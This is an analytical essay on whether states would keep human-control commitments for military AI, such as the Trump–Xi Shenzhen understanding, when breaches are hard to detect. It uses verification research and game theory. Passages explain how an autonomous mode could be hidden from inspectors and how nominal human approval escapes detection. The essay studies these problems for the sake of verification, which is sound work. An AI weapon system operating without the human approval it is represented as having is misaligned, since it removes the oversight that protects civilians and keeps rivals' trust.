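# Incentives to break human-control rules when compliance cannot be seen

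## Why breaking a human-control rule is hard to see

A human-control rule is a commitment that a person, not a machine, makes a specified decision, such as whether to attack a target. Governments and companies give such commitments to rivals who usually cannot check them. On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, by the American account, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use artificial intelligence (AI). The agreement became public a day later, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it to CNBC. No written statement released after the talks mentioned it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI).

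The governments put less in writing. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wants both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration that day on nuclear risks, reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the immunity of state officials, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with it. Back in Washington, Trump promised "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) had no details of their content or timing. The two leaders had already agreed in September on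 a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported. Such a channel is useful once something has gone wrong, but it does not let either side find out how the other's drones choose their targets.

It is also unclear exactly what Trump and Xi agreed to. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* has the fullest version of Bessent's remarks. In it, he spoke first of "any military decisions", then of "major military actions", and finally of major operations that no one should launch "without a human being involved". These are different rules, and the last would let a general approve the opening of an offensive and leave the drones to pick targets for the following month. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* likewise asked whether approval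 of a whole operation is enough or a commander must confirm each strike. The statement that Xi and President Joe Biden made in 2024 was narrower, covering only the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government has publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* pointed out at the end of November.

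The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Seventh Review Conference, which closed in Geneva on 21 November 2026, set up a two-year process to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the conference gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Government experts will work on the text in 2027 and 2028 and recommend its legal form in 2028. Because the convention operates by consensus, a single state can block a binding instrument.

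### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers call the sequence from finding a target to firing on it the "kill chain" or the loop. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon fires only after a person has approved that particular attack. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon does the same with nobody ready to intervene.

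A system operates with full autonomy when, after activation, it selects and attacks targets with no human approving the individual attack. This includes operation with a human on the loop as well as out of it, because a supervisor who could have stopped an attack has still not approved it. Anews explains that a person who activates such a weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when or where.

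The requirement to keep a human "in the loop" can be read loosely or strictly. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013), a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, examined how the US Department of Defense drew the line. The department's directive on autonomy lets a "semi-autonomous" weapon cue an operator to potential targets as long as the operator selects among them, and it defines selection as the determination that a target or group of targets is to be engaged. The directive left open whether the operator has to move a cursor onto the target, or whether saying "Go" is enough when the screen shows only one group of targets. Gubrud and Altmann wanted a much stricter standard, requiring the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's own assessment, and to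 hold fire otherwise. A state that reads the rule loosely and a state that reads it strictly can both claim to keep it, and each may honestly think the other is cheating.

### How a breach stays hidden

Inspectors could check compliance with a ban on all armed drones by examining the aircraft, because bomb bays, guns and the mounting points under a wing are visible from outside. But around 40 countries already own armed drones, and the physicist Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, does not expect them to give these up soon. A human-control rule therefore leaves the drones in service and forbids one way of operating them.

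Breaking a human-control rule is hard to detect by inspection because the same aircraft can fly under remote control or full autonomy. Under remote control, an operator studies the video and orders the attack, while under full autonomy the onboard computer does both. The airframe, sensors and missile are identical. Only the control software differs, and it need not differ by much. A semi-autonomous weapon may already find, track, identify and rank targets, and guide its own attack once it has a "go" signal. Gubrud and Altmann observed that an engineer may only have to throw a software switch or install a new program to make it fully autonomous.

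Armed forces would regard letting inspectors read their software as far too intrusive. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds that reading it might not help. Machine learning adjusts its own algorithms in ways that even talented engineers often cannot decipher, and a running algorithm leaves no visible marker. The usual view is that inspectors would also need access to all of the code, because any part they had not seen could contain the program that controls the trigger.

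Even if a state consents to an inspection and the inspectors find nothing, they know only what the aircraft contained at the time. The owner can upload different software soon after they leave, which is why Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone cannot attack autonomously.

When a drone fires on a truck, the wreck and the missile fragments are the same whether an operator many kilometres away looked at the truck for a minute and pressed a button or the on-board computer matched it to a stored profile. The evidence that distinguishes the two cases is in the operator's room and the drone's memory, both of which belong to the attacker. If the drone destroys itself on impact, its memory is also lost.

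A rival can see some signs of a violation. Altmann names two: a reaction that seems too fast for a human, and a swarm that splits into so many independent groups that the attacker could not plausibly have enough operators. To avoid the first, a violator has to slow the weapon to human speed, which gives up what Altmann regards as probably the strongest military motive for autonomy. Both signs are some evidence of a violation, but neither is proof, because a well-drilled crew already watching the target can also react fast, and the rival may have undercounted the operators.

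One serious objection is that testing could reveal a violation. Gubrud and Altmann thought that militarily potent autonomous weapons would probably need extensive testing under full autonomy, which a state would find difficult to conceal. This is plausible for a new swarming weapon designed to attack ships or tanks, but less so for a modest addition to a drone already in service. Testing is also evidence of a violation only if the rule forbids it. The Trump–Xi understanding, as Bessent described it, concerns decisions, so a state could openly test full autonomy without breaking it. Exemptions would make the evidence even harder to interpret. Gubrud and Altmann would permit automatic defences against incoming missiles where humans are too slow, and such an exemption gives a state an innocent reason to own and test software that fires by itself.

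Mittelsteadt objects that inspectors do not need to see everything. The owner could keep most of a drone's subsystems closed, including the operating system, and open the one that releases the weapon. Inspectors would then trace where its commands come from. They could follow the commands back to a human source if all of them came from parts the inspectors can see, but they would have to assume that an AI could have sent any command that can arrive from a closed part. After the visit, anti-tamper techniques would protect the approved code, and a monitor fixed to the drone would measure the radiation the running system emits, since an aberration could point to altered software. Opening only a few subsystems goes some way to meet the complaint about intrusiveness. Whether the proposal meets the complaint about replacement depends on how well the anti-tamper techniques and the monitor work.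 Mittelsteadt acknowledges that his mechanisms need further engineering research and that a sufficiently determined state could find ways to deceive inspectors. Altmann and Gubrud propose tamper-proof records of each attack, which inspectors would check afterwards. Either remedy needs the owner's consent. Altmann thinks that such records could be useful even before there is a treaty, with a trusted intermediary to vouch for them, but neither government has announced any arrangement of this kind for the Shenzhen understanding.

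### Three different secrets

"Breaking the rule" runs together three things that an outsider cannot see, and they are hidden in different places.

A state may have an autonomous mode for a weapon that is officially under human control. Gubrud and Altmann saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare such modes. Having one breaks a rule against the capability, but not a rule about who decides. A government can truthfully say that humans approve every strike while keeping an autonomous mode on the aircraft for emergencies.

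An attacker breaks the rule by switching on a weapon's autonomous mode. This can last for a single sortie, and the evidence is in the attacker's own machines. Hiding it may also take fewer people than hiding a development programme, since only a crew and its commanders need to know.

Another breach is nominal approval, in which a human formally approves the machine's decision without really judging it. The autonomous mode is off and the log records that someone pressed the button before every attack, but no inspection of the aircraft can show whether that person exercised judgement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Experiments and reports from use are needed to establish how often operators do so. This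 breach is unusual because a government can commit it without knowing, since neither its own ministry nor the enemy can see the operator's inattention.

A measure that reveals one of these hidden facts may not reveal the others. Mittelsteadt's open subsystems can help show whether a machine could fire by itself, and attack records can help show whether it did. But even a flawless record can show that a person approved an attack without showing whether they considered it carefully.

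### Companies have the same problem

The same problem can arise outside the military. A bank might promise that a loan officer, not a model, decides every refusal. The model that drafts recommendations for the officer could also send the refusals itself, and customers would receive the same letter. The bank might use this automatic mode only in busy weeks. More probably, it would keep the officer but give her so many files that she accepts whatever the model recommends. Competing banks that pay officers to read the files would bear a cost that this bank avoids, and they couldn't see that it was avoiding it. Mittelsteadt points out that companies, much like armies, guard their algorithms from competitors.

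Companies can let an outsider in more easily than states can. In the United States, six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have signed an accord on AI safety with the Trump administration. They agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and they aim to have independent board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord concerns the safety of AI models, not a decision reserved for a person, but it shows the kind of checking available. Such an auditor could discover that our bank's automatic mode was on. It would be harder to tell whether the loan officer had thought about the file, though the auditor might become suspicious if she had approved four hundred refusals in an hour.

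### Gains and alarms

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help identify when a party would keep a promise to follow a human-control rule. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a party, counting everything the party cares about. An *equilibrium* is a combination of choices in which no party can raise its payoff by changing only its own choice. *Defection* means breaking the rule while the other side expects it to be kept. If defection would raise a party's payoff, mutual compliance is not an equilibrium, even if both sides sincerely promised to comply.

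This analysis relies mainly on three quantities. The gain from defection, *g*, is what a party gains at once by breaking the rule while the other keeps it. On Altmann's reasoning, *g* depends on the enemy. The seconds lost to communication and human thought hardly matter against a much weaker opponent, but against an equal, a side can lose its target or its own weapons in that time. *g* can be negative if a government prefers human decisions for its own reasons. The detection rate, *d*, is the chance per period that an alarm follows when a party breaks the rule. An alarm is any sign that the other side treats as evidence of a violation, such as a drone that reacted suspiciously fast. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is the chance that the same alarm occurs when the party has kept the rule.

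Now let an alarm cost the suspected party a loss *L*, perhaps because its rival abandons restraint too. A party that keeps the rule still expects to lose *fL*, since false alarms happen. A party that breaks it expects to lose *dL*. Breaking the rule therefore pays when

*g* > (*d* − *f*) × *L*.

For example, if *d* is 30 per cent, *f* is 20 per cent and *L* is 50 (invented numbers), the right-hand side is 5, and any gain above 5 makes defection worthwhile. If *d* equals *f*, the right-hand side is zero and any gain is enough. Even frequent alarms therefore do not reveal a breach if they are just as frequent when the rule is kept.

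An alarm can also be weak evidence of a breach. If the party that hears it had put the chance of a breach this month at 10 per cent, then with the same rates the alarm should raise that estimate only to about 14 per cent, which is a poor basis for ending an agreement. Reducing false alarms can improve the evidence, as can detecting more breaches. If the false-alarm rate fell to 2 per cent and the detection rate stayed the same, the alarm would raise the estimate from 10 to 62.5 per cent.

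The timing of detection also matters. Mittelsteadt quotes the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who said effective verification meant detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the other side its benefit. The loss *L* exists only if the rival learns of the breach while it can still respond. If the two sides choose only once, or if the first hidden breach settles the war, *L* falls to zero and only *g* is left.

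## One-time choices: suspicion, promises and arms-race spirals

Suppose two states at war must each decide once whether to keep a human-control rule. Neither will learn of the other's choice in time to respond, so only the immediate results count. The table shows one side's payoffs, using invented numbers. The other side's payoffs are the same.

| Own choice | Other side complies | Other side defects |
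|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 0 |
| Defect, in the assurance game | 3 | 2 |
| Defect, in the prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 2 |

The two games differ only in what a side gets if it defects alone. In the *assurance game*, it gets 3, which is less than the 4 it gets from mutual compliance, perhaps because the government distrusts its own targeting software. The gain from defection, *g*, is therefore −1. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, a lone defector gets 5, so *g* is 1. In both games, each side prefers mutual compliance to mutual defection, and its worst result is to comply alone.

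Let *p* be one side's estimate of the chance that the other will comply. Complying brings 4*p* on average. In the assurance game, defecting brings 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + *p*. Complying is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. The threshold is this high because a side that wrongly trusts its rival loses 2 (it gets 0 instead of 2), while a side that wrongly distrusts it loses only 1 (3 instead of 4). A government that is 60 per cent confident that its rival will comply will therefore defect, even though it likes mutual compliance best.

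In the prisoner's dilemma, if the other side complies with probability *p*, defecting brings an expected 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, while complying brings 4*p*. Defecting brings 2 − *p* more, which is always at least 1, so complying is not worthwhile however confident a side is that the other will comply.

### How one side's safety alarms the other

Political scientists also call the assurance game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag if they all stay at their posts, but who may each run off after a rabbit. The story leaves out the *security dilemma*, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, thought this difficulty was central to international politics. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any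 coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a fleet before the First World War, the British saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were right, but they often overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the British fleet.

Autonomous drones can create the same problem. A state might install an autonomous mode so that its drones can keep fighting if the enemy jams their radio links. A rival that finds out learns only that the drones can attack without approval, and may install a similar mode to protect itself. According to Jervis, the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Under human-control rules, the two kinds of preparation are hard to tell apart, because an autonomous mode meant for emergencies is the same software as one meant for a surprise attack.

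Governments worsen suspicion when they assume that their good intentions are obvious. In 1949 US Secretary of State Dean Acheson told the Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the biblical line that the guilty flee when no one pursues them. By this reasoning, a Soviet objection was evidence of Soviet aggressiveness. A defence ministry that considers its autonomous mode plainly defensive may treat a rival's complaint the same way.

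Jervis argues that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more than anything else. The payoffs in the table support this. If a side that complies alone gets 1 instead of 0, because its defences could absorb a surprise attack, the threshold in the assurance game falls from 2/3 to 1/2. If it gets −4, the threshold rises to 6/7. Two governments with the same opinion of a rival and the same dislike of autonomous weapons can therefore reasonably make different choices. Inspection helps by raising *p*, although Jervis notes that even a perfect inspection system cannot guarantee that the other side's intentions will not change.

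### How a small doubt can spread

If only one government in twenty would break the rule whatever its rival did, each side could be 95 per cent confident that the other would comply, which is well above the threshold of 2/3, and so comply itself. This calculation assumes that the other nineteen have identical preferences and are equally calm. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, studied what happens when preferences vary and each government knows only its own.

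In their model, two governments decide at the same time whether to acquire a new weapon, which here could be an autonomous mode. If neither arms, both get 0. Arming has a cost *c*, which may be financial or psychological and which the rival cannot observe. A government that arms alone receives a small bonus *b*, and one that holds back while its rival arms suffers a harm *h*, which is larger than any government's cost. If *q* is the chance that the rival arms, the average payoff is (1 − *q*)*b* − *c* from arming and −*qh* from holding back. A government therefore arms when *c* is below (1 − *q*)*b* + *qh*. A government whose cost is below *b* arms even when it is certain that the rival will not.

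In an invented example, *h* is 10, *b* is 0.4, and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 8. The 5 per cent of governments with costs below 0.4 always arm. That 5 per cent risk makes arming worthwhile for any government with a cost below 0.88, which brings the total to 11 per cent. Every government can work this out, and the higher risk leads more of them to arm. The share rises to 18 per cent, then to 27, 37, 50, 65, 82 and finally 100, though no government has learnt anything new about its rival. Even the most reluctant government, with a cost of 8, arms, although it would have held back at a risk of 79 per cent.

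Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever a "multiplier condition" holds, meaning that for every cost *c*, the share of governments with costs of *c* or less is at least *c*/*h*. An arms race is then the only equilibrium, however small the bonus. In the example the share is *c*/8, always more than *c*/10. The condition fails if borderline governments are rare enough. If the other 95 per cent had all had costs of 6 or more, the reasoning would have stopped at the first step, since a government with a cost of 6 arms only if it thinks the risk is above 58 per cent.

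So the spiral requires both some aggressive governments and an unbroken range of governments between them and the peaceful ones, so that each group's fear is just enough to tip the next. Each side must also be unsure of the other's preferences. Baliga and Sjöström point out that this contagion cannot occur if one side's preferences are common knowledge, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. A government could therefore stop the spiral if it could make its own reluctance common knowledge, and the obvious way to try is to announce it.

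### What a promise can prove

A promise to keep a human-control rule is usually *cheap talk*, meaning that it is free to make, binds no one and cannot be checked. Economists disagree about how much such talk can achieve. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that it can be informative, because listeners act on what they hear and a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker. In one example, a job applicant knows her own ability but her employer does not. If she would be miserable in a job too hard for her, she has every reason to admit her limits, and the employer can believe her. But the employer learns nothing from her claims about her ability if she wants the better-paid job regardless.

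*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the cases between these extremes, where an informed sender wants the receiver to believe something slightly different from the truth. The receiver doesn't take precise statements at face value, because he expects the sender to shade them. Vague statements can be credible, because the sender could only exaggerate by more than he wants to. An officer who wants to impress an ally might credibly say that his operators can approve "dozens" of attacks an hour, but not that they can approve 47. Under some further assumptions, the sender can convey more when the two parties' preferences are closer.

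Rivals' interests differ more than those of the officer and his ally, and both rivals have secrets and must act. Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a promise about the speaker's own future conduct. It is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to keep it. It is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true. In the prisoner's dilemma, "we will comply" fails both tests. In the assurance game it is self-committing, because a side that expects the other to comply gets 4 by complying and 3 by defecting.

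A promise to comply still isn't self-signalling, as Aumann (1990) objected in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*. A side that plans to defect gets 3 if the other complies and 2 if the other defects. It therefore wants the other side to comply and will make the same promise as an honest side, so the listener learns nothing from the promise. Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement on the better outcome "conveys no information about what the players will do". Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

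Experiments partly support both camps. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had 160 volunteers in Manchester play ten rounds, each against a different opponent. In half of the sessions, both players first announced what they intended to do. In one game, a player who chose the safe option earned the same whatever the opponent did, and so had nothing to gain by misleading them. Announcements in that game raised the share of rounds in which both players cooperated from 2 to 70 per cent. In a game with Aumann's incentive to mislead, the share rose only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent, and players who had announced cooperation kept their word 45 per cent of the time. The share of rounds in which only one player cooperated, the worst outcome for a government that keeps its rule, rose from 27 to 47 per cent.

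Charness found much more honesty in Barcelona. Only one player in each pair sent a message, and one version of his game had the same 2/3 threshold as the table above. In that version both players cooperated in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent when nobody could send a message. The riskiness of cooperating does not seem to explain the difference from Manchester, because Charness's players did just as well in his riskiest version, which has the same 7/8 threshold as the Manchester game with the incentive to mislead. One-way messages may work better because they cannot contradict each other, or the two groups of students may have differed. Students playing for about ten dollars also risked far less than a government does.

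In one of Charness's variations, the sender had to act before writing the message, and the receiver knew this. Players cooperated only 52 per cent of the time after a promise of cooperation, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from those without messages. A government that says its drones have no autonomous mode is in a similar position, because it has already either installed the mode or not. A promise about the orders it will give next month comes before the decision, but that timing cannot make the promise reliable when *g* is positive. In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders promised cooperation 80 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of all choices were defections.

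### How talk can stop a spiral

Baliga and Sjöström answer Aumann with a result that does not rely on anyone's honesty. They let both governments announce "Dove" or "Hawk" before deciding whether to arm. Every government has a reason to say Dove, since it wants its rival to hold back. In the equilibrium they construct, the very tough governments and the normal, peaceful ones say Dove, while those in between say Hawk.

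If one government says Hawk and the other Dove, both arm. If both say Hawk, neither arms, because each has revealed that it is tough but would hold back if it were sure the other would too. If both say Dove, the normal governments hold back and the very tough ones arm.

A fairly tough government says Hawk because it cares most about knowing what its rival will do. If it said Dove, it would have to gamble that a rival who also said Dove was sincere, or else arm against everyone. Saying Hawk provokes most rivals, but the government is never caught unarmed, and it avoids an arms race with another fairly tough government. A normal government says Dove because it would rather take the gamble than provoke arms races, while a very tough one says Dove so that it can arm against a rival that trusts it.

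Aumann is therefore right that saying "Dove" does not prove a government will hold back. But it does show that the speaker is not one of the borderline governments through which fear would have spread. A normal government that hears "Dove" has to worry only that the speaker is very tough, and if very tough governments are rare enough, the risk is worth taking.

The table shows how rare they must be. It gives solutions to Baliga and Sjöström's equations for the earlier example, where costs range from 0 to 8 and the harm is 10, using the more favourable of the two equilibria of this kind. Without talk, both governments would certainly arm in either row.

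| Governments that always arm | Both hold back | One arms alone | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (*b* = 0.4) | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| 0.1 per cent (*b* = 0.008) | 86% | 10% | 4% |

As the bonus shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that either government arms. In the first row, where one government in twenty would always arm, talk prevents an arms race in most cases, but in almost a quarter of cases an honest government is alone in not arming. Baliga and Sjöström show that no cheap talk can remove this danger entirely, because a government set on arming will never warn its rival.

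The result depends on several assumptions. The gain from arming alone must be small, and governments that would always arm must be correspondingly rare. One government's motives must be independent of the other's, which is doubtful if both are responding to the same technical advance. Both must know the size of the harm and how costs are distributed. Each must act as a single decision-maker, although a real government may contain people who would welcome a breakdown. Both must also take the messages seriously, since there is always another equilibrium in which they ignore all talk. Finally, the uncertainty must be about what the rival wants. Baliga and Sjöström say cheap talk cannot be the solution if the problem is a warning system that gives false alarms.

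"Dove" is informative only because some governments choose to say "Hawk". If every government would endorse human control of weapons when asked, because refusing would look bad and agreeing has no downside, then the endorsement doesn't rule out any type of government. Trump and Xi's agreement in Shenzhen was informative only if a government with middling preferences would have refused to make it.

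Baliga and Sjöström give historical examples of their three kinds of government. In 1912 Britain hoped to avoid a battleship race with Germany, and Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year. The race went ahead, and Baliga and Sjöström interpret the episode as a sincere dove meeting a hawk. In 1935 Germany seemed more accommodating and accepted a limit of 35 per cent of the British fleet, but Hitler did not intend to respect it, and Britain was worse off for believing the promise. Baliga and Sjöström suggest that the 1963 treaty restricting nuclear tests may have been an agreement between two sincere doves. These labels come from hindsight, however, and the British knew in 1935 that they could not easily assess Hitler's real strength.

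Diplomatic statements between adversaries may matter for other reasons too. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager (2010) modelled crises in which a threatened state can seek new allies, build arms or strike first, as well as stand firm or back down. In his model, cheap talk can change what adversaries believe about each other's intentions. However, the model concerns crisis bargaining and does not address whether states keep promises when others cannot check.

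### Telling the two games apart

Much therefore depends on whether rivals are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, but the most visible evidence is consistent with both. In either game, an arms race is an equilibrium and governments have reason to promise compliance. Even sincere support for a ban with strict inspections doesn't show which game they are in, because, as Jervis observes, each side would give up its own ability to defect if doing so also removed the other's.

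A state's behavior is more revealing when the state is confident that its rival complies, or knows that the rival has no autonomous weapons. If it uses full autonomy anyway, its payoff from defecting alone is probably closer to 5 than to 3. Restraint is weaker evidence that the payoff is closer to 3. Altmann reasoned that speed matters little against a much weaker opponent, and such opponents are the most likely to lack autonomous weapons. A state could keep humans in charge against them and still be tempted to use full autonomy against an equal.

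Another clue is how a state reacts when it becomes less vulnerable. In the assurance game, a state with better defences can comply with less confidence that its rival will too. In the prisoner's dilemma, better defences make no difference as long as complying alone remains worse than mutual defection. A government that accepts tighter limits on its weapons once it can survive a surprise attack probably resisted them out of fear. If it still refuses, it may want the advantage or still be too suspicious.

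Internal documents can help if they compare the right outcomes. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. In it, the army considered what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not mention the case where neither built. The memorandum shows that the army feared being left behind, but not whether it would have preferred joint restraint to having the only railway, which is the comparison that separates the two games.

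Measurements of the military advantage from full autonomy would help with the same comparison, but they give only part of *g*, because a government may prefer human decisions even when a machine would win more engagements. Similarly, Farrell and Rabin note that people who play a prisoner's dilemma for moderate sums often behave as if they would rather cooperate if the other player does too, although Charness's players mostly did not.

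The two sides may also have different preferences. If one side has prisoner's dilemma payoffs and the other knows it, the other will defect too, even if its own payoffs are those of an assurance game. An outsider who sees both break the rule could easily conclude that both wanted to. Jervis warns that misjudging a state's motives is dangerous in either direction. Treating a frightened state as an aggressor feeds the spiral, but Britain made the opposite mistake in the 1930s when it treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances who could be satisfied.

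## Repeated games with imperfect and private signals

In a one-time prisoner's dilemma, a side gains by breaking a human-control rule however much it trusts its rival. But hostile states usually face each other for years, and a side that breaks the rule this month may lose its rival's restraint in every later month. Game theorists study such situations with *repeated games*, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly. Whether the prospect of losing the other's restraint deters a breach depends on how much each side cares about the future and how well it can tell what the other has done.

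### If both sides could see everything

The two sides now play the prisoner's dilemma every month, with the same payoffs as in the one-time game. The payoff from joint compliance is *c* (4), the payoff from joint defection is *p* (2), and the gain from defection, *g*, is still 1. Each side gives next month's payoff a weight of *δ* (delta) relative to this month's, where *δ* is between 0 and 1. This weight reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next month. A perfectly patient government that sees a 5 per cent chance each month of the contest ending has a *δ* of 0.95.

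Suppose each side sees exactly what the other did, and both comply until one breaks the rule, after which both break it permanently. Economists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. A side that breaks the rule gains *g* now and loses *c* − *p* in every later month. Discounted by *δ*, those losses add up to *δ*(*c* − *p*)/(1 − *δ*). With these payoffs, compliance is worthwhile if *δ* is at least 1/3. The threat is credible because each side does better by breaking the rule when the other is going to break it.

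The *folk theorem* generalises this. If players see everything and are patient enough, almost any average payoffs the game allows can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could force it down to. Compliance can therefore be an equilibrium, but so can breaking the rule every month, or an arrangement in which one side complies more often than the other.

### A public alarm that is sometimes wrong

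Now suppose nobody sees a breach directly, but a public alarm sometimes sounds, for example when a neutral body reports that a drone reacted too fast for a human. The alarm sounds with probability *f* in a month when both sides comply and with probability *d* in a month when one side breaks the rule. It does not identify which side broke it. Both sides comply until the first alarm and break the rule in every month after it.

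Let *W* be what the agreement is worth to a side beyond joint defection. It brings an extra *c* − *p* this month and survives into the next with probability 1 − *f*, so *W* = (*c* − *p*) + *δ*(1 − *f*)*W*, which gives *W* = (*c* − *p*)/(1 − *δ*(1 − *f*)). A side that breaks the rule for one month gains *g* and raises its chance of losing *δW* from *f* to *d*. Compliance is therefore worthwhile when

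*g* ≤ *δ*(*d* − *f*)(*c* − *p*) / (1 − *δ*(1 − *f*)).

This is the earlier condition *g* ≤ (*d* − *f*)*L*, except that the loss *L* now follows from the value of the agreement. Wolitzky (2024, *Lectures 5–6*) reaches the same condition for two partners who each decide whether to work or shirk.

If *δ* is 0.95, even poor detection can sustain compliance. With no false alarms, *d* has to be only about 2.6 per cent, because a side that is caught loses 38 times what it gained. The requirement rises to 4.1 per cent if *f* is 1 per cent and to 10.1 per cent if *f* is 5 per cent. If *d* equals *f*, compliance cannot be sustained at any value of *δ*.

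Patience can also fail to sustain compliance when *d* is well above *f*. With a detection rate of 30 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.79 at a *δ* of 0.95, and it stays below 1 however close *δ* comes to 1. An agreement with so many false alarms will probably end soon even if both sides comply, so a side has little to lose by breaking it. With these payoffs, patience can sustain compliance only if *d* is more than one and a half times *f*.

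Even when the threat prevents cheating, false alarms lower both sides' payoffs. If *f* is 5 per cent, the agreement lasts 20 months on average, and each side's average payoff is 3.03 instead of 4. Wolitzky notes that very patient sides do even worse, because they care mostly about the distant future, and a false alarm will almost certainly have ended the agreement by then.

A temporary punishment wastes less than a permanent one. The classic case is Green and Porter's 1984 model of a cartel. The firms see only the market price, which depends on everyone's output and on random swings in demand, so they cannot tell cheating from weak demand. A low enough price sets off a price war, and after a fixed time the firms return to restraint. They know that nobody cheats in equilibrium, but without the price war cheating would be profitable. Under a human-control rule with *d* at 30 per cent and *f*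 at 5 per cent, suspending the rule for three months after each alarm would deter a breach, but two months would be too short. The average payoff rises from 3.03 to 3.76. By Wolitzky's calculation, adapted to these payoffs, no arrangement that punishes both sides alike can do better than *c* − *gf*/(*d* − *f*), which is 3.8 here. This ceiling does not depend on *δ*, so once governments are patient enough to comply at all, only better evidence raises it.

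Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti found a general way to work out which payoffs are achievable in a repeated game with a public signal. A payoff is achievable if it can be split into a payoff today and a promised future payoff for each possible signal, such that nobody gains by deviating and every promised payoff is itself achievable. An analyst starts with all the payoffs the game allows, removes those that fail this test, and repeats the test on the rest until no more are removed. The method works because both sides see the same signals and so always agree on which promise applies.

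If the alarm also shows which side broke the rule, the sides can avoid most of the waste. In Wolitzky's example, the suspected partner pays the other a fine, and the payments cancel out on average. With *d* at 30 per cent and *f* at 5 per cent, a fine of *g*/(*d* − *f*), or 4, would remove the gain from a breach and leave both sides with their full 4 a month. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved a folk theorem in 1994 for public signals that distinguish one player's deviations from another's. Enemies are unlikely to send each other money, but the suspected side could in principle keep the rule for some months while the other is free to break it. It is hard to imagine a government at war accepting this when it knows the alarm is false.

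The kind of evidence also matters when the sides can react quickly. Wolitzky explains a result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce in which news arrives at random moments. If the news is an alarm that sounds more often when someone cheats, compliance can last even when the sides review it daily instead of monthly. If it is reassuring news that arrives more often when both comply, such as leaked recordings of operators calling off attacks, symmetric punishments fail to sustain compliance as reviews become more frequent. Recordings are so rare on a daily scale that a day without one is almost no evidence of cheating, and sides that already cooperate fully have no better reward to offer when one appears.

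### When each side hears its own alarm

Rivals rarely see the same warning signs. Each army's technicians examine the radar tracks and wreckage of enemy drones and keep their conclusions secret. This is *private monitoring*, in which each side gets its own noisy evidence of the other's conduct and does not know what the other saw.

Suppose both sides are certain to comply this month, and each plans to break the rule from next month if its own alarm sounds. If side A's alarm sounds, A must conclude that it was false, because B was certain to comply. If the two sides' errors are independent, A also learns nothing about whether B heard an alarm, so its expectations of B's conduct next month don't change. If complying would have been A's best choice without the alarm, it still is, and A ignores the alarm. B can foresee that a breach would go unpunished, so these plans cannot form an equilibrium.

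Wolitzky (2024) proves this in *Lecture 8* for a two-period game in which each player's planned action is strictly better for it than any other. Both players defect in the first period, even if the signals are almost perfect, because a player who sees an alarm will think a one-in-a-million error likelier than a breach that never happens in equilibrium. Matsushima (1991) extended the result to indefinitely repeated games in which players ignore information that is uninformative about the other player and do not randomise.

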